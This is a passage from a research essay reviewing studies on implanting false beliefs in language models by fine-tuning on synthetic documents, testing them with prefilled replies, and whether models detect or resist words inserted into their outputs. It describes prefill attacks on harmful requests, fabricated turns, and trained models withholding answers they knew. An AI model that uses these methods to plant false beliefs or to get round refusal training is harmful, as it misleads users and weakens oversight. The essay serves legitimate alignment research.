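In the first test of robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced agreement with the false claims only slightly in the models trained on documents, but substantially in the prompted models. In the Kansas case, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly answered that it had been defeated. Direct editing performed poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent story.

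The prompted model's weights never changed, so it certainly still had the old information. But it applied the false claims to related tasks about as readily as the document-trained models did. Using a claim in related tasks is therefore not enough to show that the claim has replaced the old information.

The researchers also asked models to find what was false in a text that stated the claim. Document-trained models usually failed, except on the least plausible claims. The Kansas model, told that a model with false beliefs had written the text, quibbled about the legal status of the six-week ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed. In a related test, having models criticize the answers they had just given greatly reduced their agreement with the egregious claims. In some cases, attributing the answer to another model reduced agreement further, and Casademunt and colleagues later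 found much the same with one of their censored models.

In the debates, Claude argued against the claim over four turns. Document-trained models mostly defended it with details from their training documents, whereas prompted models often gave it up. However, Claude's arguments were weak in the Kansas debate that Slocum and colleagues published. It questioned whether such a narrow win could change the law so quickly, but never mentioned the actual result. Sticking to the claim in that debate is therefore less impressive than doing so against good evidence.

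*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that role-plays believing it. Slocum and colleagues partly address this with a control in which they told the original model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on ordinary questions but, unlike the document-trained models, did poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its answers. The document-trained models are evidently doing something other than following an instruction to pretend, but they could still be playing a role that training has made robust enough to survive such instructions.

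### The inverse-cube law of gravity

One of the egregious claims passed some tests and failed others. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses, m₁ and m₂, as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where G is a constant and r is the distance between them. The training documents replaced r² with r³. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter under the true law and to an eighth under the false one. Slocum and colleagues report that the trained model used the cubic law when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when they asked for a critique of a text that stated it.

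The physics problems suggest that training changed more than how answers begin, because the exponent in a worked problem usually appears partway through and later numbers depend on it. The false law also affected less direct reasoning, such as estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The critique suggests that the model had kept enough information to reject the cubic law, which conflicts with much of what astronomy texts contain. For circular orbits, the length of a planet's year grows as r^1.5 under the true law and as r² under the false one. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so its year should last about 29 Earth years under the true law and about 90 under the false one. The real figure is 29. The claim about a vote in Kansas may have survived the critique because the result of the vote has fewer consequences that a model could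 check in this way.

But asking for a critique implies that the text contains an error, so a model could find the error just by picking the least likely statement. Researchers could check for this by requesting the same critique of a correct text about gravity. If the model then rejected the inverse-square law, its earlier success would be weak evidence of which law it had retained.

If a researcher prefilled this model's answer with a statement that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the model might well continue with correct physics. The researcher might then conclude that the training had been shallow, but the physics problems are evidence against that. The model can evidently use either law depending on the task, which makes it a candidate for in-between belief.

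The overall pattern fits the gradient argument's prediction that detailed false stories should affect more of a reply than a bare denial does. But Slocum and colleagues tested behaviour and did not measure where in a reply the models' predictions had changed.

### Longer reasoning and early commitment

Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice that a claim conflicts with its other information. To test this, the researchers implanted six of the claims, excluding the one about gravity, in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They instructed the model to use between 0 and 30 steps, to reason with increasing rigour, or to think for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day. They also controlled the length directly by cutting off reasoning that ran too long and by blocking the token that ends the reasoning when the model was about to finish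 too soon. In every version, they told it to think critically and consider possible contradictions.

None of these methods consistently reduced agreement with the false claims. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model only repeated itself after that. In one passage about the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F, the model described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer.

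Slocum and colleagues then checked how often reasoning that had settled on the true or the false answer later switched to the other. They found switches in either direction in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. These usually went from false to true on egregious claims and from true to false on more plausible ones.

This could mean that the model already has a stable answer when it starts writing, or that it sticks to whatever it happens to write first. A stable answer doesn't easily explain why passages that begin on opposite sides both tend to stay there, though it could if some questions reliably led to the true answer and others to the false one.

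### Comparing openers in both directions

If models seldom reverse an early commitment, a prefilled commitment is a poor test by itself. Suppose 95 per cent of the tram model's continuations describe trams after a prefilled "Yes", and 95 per cent deny the trams after a prefilled "No". The model may simply be following the prefilled word, so the "Yes" result alone is not strong evidence that the old information has survived.

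The difference between the two rates of reversal is more informative. In this example both rates are 5 per cent, so the model leans neither way. If it abandoned "No" 40 per cent of the time and "Yes" only 5 per cent, it would lean towards "Yes", the old answer, by 35 percentage points. Repeating the comparison on the model before fine-tuning would show how far training had shifted the lean. What the model writes after each opener would also matter, since an accurate date for the tramway is harder to explain as mere consistency with the opener.

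When reversals are rare, this comparison needs a lot of data. By the usual statistical formula, a researcher would need about 750 replies per opener to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between reversal rates of 3 and 6 per cent. A neutral opener is often more practical because it doesn't commit the model to an answer.

Slocum and colleagues counted the times a model reversed a commitment it had made itself. Wang and colleagues' video-game example suggests that a model may be less bound by commitments someone else supplies.

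One of Slocum and colleagues' experiments compared both directions, although it supplied evidence instead of a commitment. They gave the model an unfinished reply that already included a web search result giving either the true account or the false one. The true account greatly reduced agreement with the implanted claims. This does not by itself show that suppressed knowledge returned, because the false account also had a strong effect on the original model, which had never trained on the false documents. For most kinds of claim, the original model adopted the false account about as often as the trained model adopted the true one. The researchers conclude that the effect comes from a general sensitivity to authoritative text, whichever side it supports.

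### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document training requires a new model for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would adopt any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact in the marked section before each document, then tested the model on false facts it hadn't seen in training. A reply counted as a success only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9 per cent for the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000.

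The adopted claims were less secure when the user pushed back, first by asking whether the model was sure of its answer and then by saying that authoritative sources contradicted it. The fine-tuned model kept to the claim more often than the original model did, but not reliably. Models trained on documents about one particular fact kept to the claim more often.

Giving way could mean that the model had represented the claim as false all along. To look for signs of this, Sutradhar and Roger used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers as the model processed an answer. They gave the original model answers written by the fine-tuned model, since the original model would not assert the false facts in the same way. In the original model, these words appeared much more strongly for those answers than for answers to prompts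 with no false fact. In the fine-tuned model, they appeared no more strongly for false facts in the marked section than for true ones.

This makes it less likely that push-back exposed a hidden rejection of the claim. The model may instead have deferred to a user who cited authorities. Applying the same push-back to true facts would help test that. The lens is imperfect evidence, though, because a model could represent a claim as false in a way that these words don't capture.

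The result for the original model indicates that a model can process an assertion someone else wrote while its activations show signs of rejecting it. Researchers could add the same reading to prefill tests, taking it while a model continues a prefilled claim to see whether the model is merely extending the text.

### Training on first-person reactions

Many trained self-descriptions come from short replies rather than long documents. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how far the effects of such replies spread. They made six versions of each of ten models, training each version on about 343 brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each version's reactions all came from one belief about the self (being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these), but almost never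 named it.

The researchers then presented situations from a questionnaire written by clinicians, each with six possible replies. They did not ask the model to write anything. Instead, they gave it each reply and calculated

score = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | the situation and the earlier tokens)

where n is the number of tokens in the reply. They counted the reply with the highest score as the model's choice. Because the score averages over the whole reply, it doesn't show whether training changed mainly the opening tokens or later ones.

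The training had covered only immediate reactions, but choices also shifted on five other kinds of question, including how the model coped with events and explained them. Across the ten models, the share of choices that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from an average of 16.7 per cent. Between 44 and 88 per cent of this shift remained with an ordinary assistant prompt or no prompt.

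Some effects extended to quite different tasks. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. When the researchers removed that option, these models got about as many questions right as models trained on the "capable" reactions. On questions that both groups could answer, the "incapable" models had chosen "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Training had changed whether they answered without removing the information they needed. Models trained on the "worthless" reactions were also less likely to state a need of their own.

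Other behaviour changed little, or not as the theory predicted. The models became neither more nor less conformist, and they gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1 per cent of questions testing for a broader turn towards harmful behaviour. Training on the "unlovable" reactions had no clear behavioural effect of its own. Factual accuracy was mostly unchanged, although in Qwen3-8B it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower after training on negative beliefs than on positive ones.

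Short replies can therefore have effects well beyond their content. But putting the belief in the prompt reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. Slocum and colleagues also found that prompted claims spread to related tasks, then collapsed when the model was told to doubt them. Wu and colleagues did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence, so the spread they found doesn't show how firmly the models held these beliefs.

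### The missing experiment

The most direct test of whether trained assertions are shallow would be to fine-tune a model only on short question-and-answer pairs that assert a claim, then prefill its replies. A limited search found no such experiment. The results above come from long documents, facts in a prompt, or reactions that leave the belief unstated, so they can't replace this test.

When Slocum and colleagues replaced their varied training documents with paraphrases of a single account, models did about as well on direct questions but applied the claim much less in related tasks. Repetition may therefore teach a model to assert a claim without making it use the claim widely. Training on generated conversations worked as well as training on documents, but only if the model learned to predict both the user's messages and the assistant's. The usual practice of training only on the assistant's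 replies, which here were detailed explanations rather than one-line assertions, was less effective.

Developers train models to deny being conscious when asked directly, so these denials are an obvious candidate for the experiment. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models about their preferences, had them write from a creative prompt of their own choice, and then asked about their experience. A denial at the first stage was the best predictor of a denial at the last. Models that had chosen a creative prompt about consciousness were less likely to deny it later, which DeTure takes as a sign that denial depends on context and isn't a stable property. But because the models chose their own prompts, a tendency to talk about consciousness could explain both the choice and the later answer. The early denial also remained in the conversation and could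 have influenced later answers.

Even a successful prefill test of a model's denial of consciousness would be hard to interpret. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that models may describe experiences by drawing on what people have written about themselves, without any experience behind the words. A model that stopped denying consciousness after a prefilled opening might only have gone back to imitating that kind of writing. Researchers would do better to start with a factual question whose answer is known, such as whether a town had trams. They could train one copy of a model on one-line denials and another on detailed false documents, then compare both with the original after the same prefilled openings.

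## Models that notice or resist words put in their mouths

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original after the same prefilled opening assumes that both models treat the opening as their own words. If a model can tell that someone else wrote them, it may be reacting to the test when it continues. Wang and colleagues, who also produced the video-game example, studied this in June 2026 and distinguished two responses. Detection means that the model says, when asked, that the words are not its own. Resistance means that it returns to its usual answer, whether or not it comments on the words.

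### Questions with stable answers

A model that abandons a harmful opening may be refusing the content without noticing anything odd about its source. Wang and colleagues therefore used trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 of them, avoiding politics, ethics and anything with a correct answer, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. GPT-5 then paraphrased each question seven times, adding a phrase that pressed the model to choose.

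The researchers kept a question for a model only if that model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. A model choosing at random would do so on about 24, so most of these answers reflect real tendencies.

For each remaining question, the researchers inserted text for or against the model's usual choice into its reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. In the main comparison, the tested model had written this text itself in a separate conversation, where the researchers told it which side to take. After the model replied, they asked whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

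### Detection without resistance, and resistance without detection

A model could catch every insertion by always answering "not me", so Wang and colleagues, like Casademunt and colleagues, report balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50 per cent:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [P("me" | the model's own reply) + P("not me" | inserted text)]

When the inserted reasoning opposed its preference, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6 per cent. It never disowned a genuine reply, so it must have disowned about 35 per cent of these insertions. It resisted 48.6 per cent of them.

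The two responses often came apart. These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the text opposed its usual choice:

| Where the text went | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | about 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 resisted a prefill in one case when asked whether to organize folders by colour or by text label. It usually chose labels, but the prefilled answer praised colour-coding and stopped partway through a sentence claiming an advantage over labels. The model finished the sentence as its grammar required, then wrote that it would actually lean towards labels.

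Across the eight models in the study, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08. Four of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) detected almost nothing but still resisted some of the opposing text.

### Style and preference

To find out what drives each response, Wang and colleagues had other models rewrite the inserted text in those models' own styles while keeping its arguments. For Opus 4.5, the rewriting multiplied the odds of detection, defined as p/(1 − p) for a probability p, by 4.7. Changing the text from agreeing with the model's preference to opposing it multiplied the odds by only 1.7.

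For resistance, preference mattered far more than rewriting. Text that opposed a model's preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, enough to raise a rate of 3 per cent to 50 per cent, while rewriting had no clear effect in the main analysis. All eight models resisted opposing text more. The effect of style on detection was less general. It was strong in the three Claude models but absent in Gemini 3 Flash, which responded more to whether the text opposed its preference.

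The resistance result follows partly from how resistance is defined. To resist text that agrees with its usual choice, a model has to abandon that choice, which a model with a stable preference will seldom do. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the models were not just contradicting whatever came before. It is the same two-way test as prefilling both "Yes" and "No" in the tram case.

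The researchers also tried questions that Opus 4.5 had answered less consistently. Its resistance rose steeply with the number of times it had originally chosen the same option, while detection stayed about the same. This is the best evidence in the study that resistance reflects a disposition the model already had.

The gap between resisting inserted words and noticing them was even wider for preferences about ethics and the model's own values. On 331 such questions, filtered for consistency in the same way, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8 per cent of opposing reasoning, but its balanced accuracy fell to 52.7 per cent, close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed the question or treated the inserted words as its own mistake. In one conversation, after a fabricated turn in which it condemned waking a niece for school, Opus 4.5 reversed its position and said its first response had been "overthinking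 it to an absurd degree".

Imitating the model's style can make detection much less likely. When the writer of the inserted text saw five of Opus 4.5's ordinary replies first, detection fell to 6 per cent for reasoning and to zero for the other two placements. Resistance also fell, but by less.

### Cues unrelated to authorship

Some apparent detection depends on accidental formatting. In the Claude tests, a tag in the visible reply marked the imitation reasoning passage. When Wang and colleagues let Opus 4.5 explain why it had judged that such a reply was not its own, 97 per cent of its explanations cited unusual structure, mainly this tag. But the published examples of its untampered replies contain the same tag, so the tag is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the reasons a model gives may differ from what produced its answer.

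Hidden formatting caused a similar problem in tests on longer transcripts. Inspect, the software that reloaded the transcripts, had added tags containing message identifiers to replies by GPT-5.2. Inspect's viewer didn't show these tags to people, but they were in the input to Opus 4.5, which sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points.

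Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were also more likely to claim a programming transcript as their own if the work in it had succeeded. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed to remember the whole thinking process. Claude Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly all the programming transcripts, including most of its own successful ones.

To compare models on the same material, the researchers took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source. They asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had changed that turn. Opus 4.6 did best. Given a random replaced turn and a random original turn, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. But the tested models hadn't written the original turns either, so the test measures whether a model notices that one turn doesn't match its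 neighbours.

When the researchers only asked the models to continue these conversations, fewer than 1 per cent of continuations mentioned tampering. If a model continues from a prefilled opening without mentioning the tampering, that is therefore poor evidence that it would not detect the tampering if asked.

### Whether the model meant to say it

The input to a model does not record who wrote each token, so it is not obvious how a model could recognize inserted words, apart from their style. One possibility is that it compares the words that appeared with what it was about to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. The model could make this comparison because its activations while processing the user's message already contain information about its likely reply, and it can still draw on those activations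 later.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. Models typically called it an accident. Next, he repeated the exchange after changing the activations, h, over the original sentence:

h′ = h + α × v

Here v represents the forced word and α sets the strength of the change. Lindsey obtained v by recording the activations for a prompt about the word and subtracting the average over prompts about other words.

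Adding v before the forced reply, at a suitable layer and strength, made Claude Opus 4.1 disown the forced word less often. Sometimes the model also invented a reason why the word had come to mind. The reduction depended on v matching the forced word, and adding v after the forced reply did not have a similar effect. This is good evidence that the model's answer depends partly on its earlier internal state and not only on rereading the conversation. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, but Lindsey describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

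If a model recognizes a prefill by its low probability, a disowned prefill may be weak evidence about the model's beliefs. In the tram example, the fine-tuned model gives "Yes" a probability of only 5 per cent before its reply begins. If it disowns a prefilled "Yes", it may just be detecting that low probability. Fine-tuning produced the low probability, but could have left the model's information about the trams unchanged. For the same reason, the model might disown an unlikely word that it had chosen itself.

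Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten open-weight models after prefilled replies to harmful requests. Where the prefill had changed whether a model refused, the model still claimed the reply as intended 25.3 per cent of the time on average. Models also disown some ordinary replies, so the researchers calculated

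recognition gap = P(claims the reply | no prefill) − P(claims the reply | prefill)

The largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B, which still claimed 12.7 per cent of its prefilled replies. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

A model could have a large gap without recognizing words it didn't write. In this comparison, the replies without a prefill were mostly refusals and those with one were mostly harmful, so a model that disowned harmful text whoever wrote it would also have a large gap. Nguyen and colleagues' other results support this reading. When models disowned a reply, they mostly cited safety or their rules about refusing. Editing the models' weights to remove a direction associated with refusal reduced the gap almost to zero, although removing a random direction also reduced it in most cases.

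The models' answers also depended on what they were asked. When asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B almost always said no, with or without a prefill. So Qwen3-14B denied intending most of its prefilled replies but rarely said anyone had tampered with them. Training could make models' answers about intention more accurate, but it didn't improve their answers about tampering. It also made most of the models easier to steer with a prefilled opening.

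### How resistance and detection affect a prefill test

If a model returns to its usual answer after an opposing prefill, that is some evidence that its disposition to give that answer extends past the opening of the response. In Wang and colleagues' study, models returned to their usual answers after about 25 words of contrary text, well beyond the few tokens where shallow training has most of its effect. If the tram model returns to its trained denial after a prefilled "Yes", the fine-tuning has probably changed more than the first word, unless the model has also had recovery training and is using a general ability to change course.

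A fabricated earlier turn is weaker evidence, because the model can still begin its next reply with the denial. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 resisted fabricated turns, although its preferences were not deliberately trained assertions.

When a model detects a prefill, either result of the test is harder to interpret. The model might discard the opening and repeat the trained denial, so the researcher would see no reversion even if the old information were intact. It might instead continue the opening as it would if asked to finish someone else's text, which would be weak evidence of what the model would assert for itself. Opus 4.5 followed 28 per cent of the opposing answer openings and, when asked afterwards, identified them as foreign.

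But a model that says "not me" after a reply may not have noticed anything while writing it. The question described prefill attacks, and detection was lower when the researchers left that description out. Letting Opus 4.5 reason before answering raised its balanced accuracy on opposing reasoning from 72 to 96 per cent, which suggests that much of the detection can happen after the question is asked.

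A separate experiment shows more directly that suspicion can change a reply. Wang and colleagues warned Opus 4.5 at the start of the conversation that some of its words might not be its own. Its resistance to opposing text rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where they inserted the text. The warning also made it less reliable in genuine conversations, where the rate at which it departed from its own previous answer rose from 1 to 12 per cent.

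These problems probably had little effect on the experiments with concealed facts and censored models, which mostly used Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues tested two related models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-coder, and neither detected ordinary insertions. Gemma did detect insertions when the style was strange enough, flagging 95.7 per cent of text rewritten as internet baby talk but only 1 per cent of text in capitals with extra exclamation marks. Detection is a greater concern for recent Claude models, and for any test whose supplied text sounds unlike the model.

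### Which models outsiders can still prefill

Recent Claude models have also become harder to test with prefilled replies. Anthropic's documentation page *Errors* lists Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview as rejecting them. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes one exception. If a model refuses partway through a reply, a developer can sometimes pass the unfinished text to another model to continue. The text has to be what the first model produced, so researchers can't use this to supply their own words.

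Wang and colleagues prefilled Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has set retirement dates of 30 November 2026 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Opus 4.5, but lists none for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's older guide restricted prefilling to replies without extended thinking, the company's name for reasoning before an answer, so outsiders couldn't use it to see how Claude's reasoning would continue from a sentence they had written.

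Researchers can still fabricate earlier turns to test whether a newer Claude model stands by a position attributed to it, but they can't use those turns to get past the opening it was trained to give.

Wang and colleagues tested prefilling on 75 combinations of model and hosting service, covering 14 developers, by giving each one three unfinished sentences. Only 23 continued all three properly. Others started afresh or repeated the supplied words, so a service can accept a prefilled message without making the model continue from it. Researchers should check that prefilling works on their chosen service before they interpret a model's return to its trained answer as resistance.

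Researchers can still run all of these tests on models with public weights, and can also compare token probabilities and activations. But the three open-weight models in Wang and colleagues' preference study detected almost none of the ordinary insertions, so experiments on them may reveal little about how a model behaves once it recognizes a prefill.

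## Hidden belief, stored information or output habit

Suppose the tram model doesn't detect that a "Yes" was prefilled, and continues it with the year the line opened and the name of the depot. The model may still believe that the town had trams, it may have stored the information without believing it, or it may only be extending the text. Further experiments can help decide between these readings, but the answer also depends on what it would mean for a language model to believe something.

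### Details that the researcher did not write

The argument for hidden belief starts from information the model adds to the prefill. If the researcher writes only "Yes" and the model adds the correct year, 1901, the year must have come from the model. Suppose the model also includes a tram when it plans a journey across the town in 1910, without any prefill. The information then affects the model's plans as well as its answers. If believing a claim largely means relying on it in this way, the model believed the town had trams all along, and fine-tuning changed only its answer to the direct question.

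One objection is that a model can supply content it does not believe. Given the beginning of a flat-earth pamphlet that doesn't mention ice, a model will probably add that a wall of ice surrounds the oceans. This detail comes from the model, yet the same model will calculate flight distances on a globe. Similarly, a historian of astronomy can explain planet by planet how the Sun and planets circle the Earth in Ptolemy's system, although she rejects that system.

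A defender of hidden belief can respond that the tram information guides the model's other answers, whereas flat-earth claims don't. This is a good response, but it makes the journey plan the main evidence for belief, since the prefilled reply shows at most that the information is present.

A model that uses a claim in other tasks may still not believe it. The prompted models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments applied false claims widely, then often gave them up under pressure. So the defender should also check whether the tram model keeps relying on the old information when someone challenges it.

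### Information without endorsement

Training a model to deny that the town had trams does not necessarily erase what it learned about them. The model might still need the old account to summarize a guidebook that mentions the trams. A trained model might plan the 1910 journey by horse bus and defend its denial against contrary evidence, but still give 1901 after a prefilled "Yes". Such a model would seem to have kept the tram history as something a person might say, but stopped relying on it.

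A critic could object that "endorse" has no clear meaning when applied to a language model. A historian can say that she rejects a theory she is describing, and we can check this against the rest of her work. A language model uses the same weights to assert a claim, quote it or invent it for a story, and its output need not indicate which it is doing. "Stored but not endorsed" might therefore only be a label for any claim that a researcher obtained through a prefilled or forced continuation.

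The distinction is easier to defend if endorsing a claim means relying on it when nothing in the text favours either claim. Researchers can test this with tasks like the journey plan. If the model relies on trams in some tasks and horse buses in others, this definition gives no single answer, which may be an accurate description of the model.

### Extending the text

The most sceptical reading does not require the model to have a belief or any information about this particular town, because a model might follow "Yes" with a fluent tram history whether or not the town had trams.

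This explains why the model writes a tram history, but not why the history is accurate. Suppose that tramways of this kind opened at a roughly steady rate over 40 years. A model with no information about the town would give the right year about 2.5 per cent of the time. If the trained model gives the right year, 1901, in 60 per cent of its replies, it almost certainly has some information about the town's trams. The sceptic can accept this and say that the model extends text with the help of stored information, but that view is close to the previous reading.

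Some sceptics argue that a system that only predicts text can't have beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a system achieves it. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and humans came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. Predicting text might likewise be easier for a system that represents which statements are true. They think researchers should investigate this possibility, and they accept that language models may have no such representation.

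The sceptical argument that the reversion merely continues the preceding text also applies to the trained denial. Once the model has written "No", a denial is likely to follow, just as a history of the trams is likely to follow "Yes". Anyone who dismisses the reversion for this reason should therefore be cautious about treating the model's usual answer as its belief.

### Who the model is writing as

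An opener also indicates who is speaking. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character, or more precisely as keeping a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation proceeds. On this view, a prefilled reply may change which character the model is playing, and the claim it reverts to may belong to the new character.

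One way to express this idea in terms of probabilities is

P(next token | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(next token | character, text)

where the sum runs over all the characters who might be speaking. This doesn't require the network to contain a separate component for each character, and Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether it represents them explicitly.

Suppose that before the reply begins, the tram model gives a probability of 95 per cent to an assistant who denies the trams and 5 per cent to a local historian who remembers them. The assistant would start with "Yes" 1 per cent of the time and the historian 80 per cent. Overall, the model then starts with "Yes" about 5 per cent of the time:

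0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.0095 + 0.04 = 0.0495

A prefilled "Yes" turns the historian from an unlikely speaker into the most likely one, with a probability of 0.04/0.0495, or about 81 per cent. The accurate history that follows is what this historian would say, and the assistant may never have changed its position.

The plain-text experiments on censored Chinese models offer some support for this. Casademunt and colleagues found that a model's continuations often contained both accurate claims and false official ones, but attributed them to different speakers, presenting the false ones as what a censored system would say.

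The objection also affects what counts as the model's original view. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the base model has no authentic voice to uncover. When users get a chatbot to make threats, they say, this shows that the underlying model can play an unpleasant character, not that it has an agenda of its own. If they are right, the answer before fine-tuning was no more the model's own than the trained denial, and a reversion to that answer shows only that an older character is still available.

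However, their argument concerns base models. They say it is unclear how well the description fits fine-tuned models, where the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. A model trained extensively as one assistant might use that character's information and habits in almost everything it writes.

Researchers can also test the persona explanation by changing the speaker. If the tram information belongs to one character, it should appear only when that character is speaking. If the assistant, a novelist and a travel agent all say the town has trams, the information is not specific to any of them. Openers that keep the assistant's usual tone would also help, because they give the model less reason to infer a new speaker.

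Repeating the same prefilled reply also helps distinguish stored information from invention. Shanahan and colleagues use twenty questions as an example. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object may name a different one each time the user regenerates its final answer, because it never chose one. In the tram case, opening dates that vary widely from sample to sample would suggest invention. A stable date suggests that the model has stored it, though the stored date may be wrong. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which would therefore keep naming France, the 2018 winner, as champion.

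### Whether the network or the assistant believes

The readings partly disagree about what could hold the beliefs. Candidates include the network, whose weights store the information that every character draws on, and the assistant, the character whose words users normally see. Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in the network's internal representations. Shanahan and colleagues think the network has no beliefs, and that a character can only appear to have them, to the extent that the model plays it convincingly.

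These choices lead to different conclusions from the same result. Suppose the tram model denies the trams and plans journeys by horse bus whenever it writes as the assistant, but describes the trams accurately when it writes as a historian. The network has the information, but the assistant behaves like someone who doesn't believe it. To conclude that the assistant has a hidden belief, a researcher would need evidence from the assistant's own unforced replies. The gender models that Cywiński and colleagues trained provided this kind of evidence, because the assistant itself gave the tailored health advice.

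### What a believer is disposed to do

A dispositional account of belief lets us weigh all these kinds of evidence together. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2002) argues that each belief has a dispositional stereotype, the cluster of dispositions people associate with it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, look there when she wants a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest, conclude that the fridge isn't empty, and feel surprised if she finds no beer. On this account, to believe something is to match its stereotype closely enough, and in the respects that matter in the context, with no single disposition being necessary or sufficient.

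On this account, neither a trained denial nor a forced assertion can settle what a model believes. Even a person's sincere agreement with a claim isn't enough to show full belief. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), Schwitzgebel argues that someone who endorses a claim intellectually fully believes it only if they also live accordingly. His example is the claim that poor workers deserve as much respect as well-paid people.

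Applying Schwitzgebel's account to language models requires changing it, because he wrote it for human beings and gave an important place to conscious experiences such as the feeling of surprise. Nobody knows whether language models have conscious experiences. Researchers can still check whether a model fits the rest of the stereotype, including what it says, how it acts and what it infers, but even a perfect fit there would not satisfy the account as he states it.

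The account allows for excuses. If Joe doesn't offer his guest a beer because he is stingy, or because his voice would set off a bomb, his silence doesn't count against his believing that he has beer. But if he denies having any, and he has not misunderstood the question, is not lying, and is under no outside pressure, it is natural to conclude that he doesn't realize the beer is there.

Whether fine-tuning provides an excuse depends on what produces the denial. A model that keeps a secret in pursuit of some aim resembles Joe hiding his beer, so its denial would count little against the hidden belief. But if a model has only learned to produce "No" after a certain question, it has no comparable reason to conceal anything, and its denial is a real departure from the stereotype for believing in the trams, even if the rest of its behavior fits.

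### Removing a mask or applying one

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually describe a disposition by its characteristic manifestation under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for instance, breaks when someone drops it. But a fragile glass in thick packing may survive the fall. Philosophers call this masking, a term that *Unfinkable dispositions* credits to Mark Johnston.

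The comparison fits a prefilled reply in two opposite ways, and both predict the same continuation. Fine-tuning might be the packing, in which case the model is still disposed to say that the town had trams, and the prefilled "Yes" removes what was stopping it. Or the prefill might be the packing, in which case the model is disposed to deny that the town had them, and the forced "Yes" prevents the denial.

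One way to choose between them is to ask which influence belongs to the model. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss people who make mistakes when they try to follow a rule. They argue against saying that such a person has a straightforward disposition to follow the rule, masked by other dispositions, because some of the interfering dispositions are fairly permanent and internal to the person. By the same reasoning, fine-tuning is a poor candidate for a mask, since its effects are stored in the model's weights and last until the model is trained again. The prefill comes from outside and lasts for one reply, so it is more like the packing.

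This doesn't settle the matter, because other philosophers accept that an object's own features can mask its dispositions. It may also be simpler to say that the model has two real dispositions. It denies that there are trams when a user asks, and describes them when its reply already begins with "Yes". A prefill test reveals the second disposition, which ordinary questions would seldom show. Whether that disposition amounts to a hidden belief depends on how much of the model's other behaviour is consistent with it.

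### When mixed results mean in-between belief

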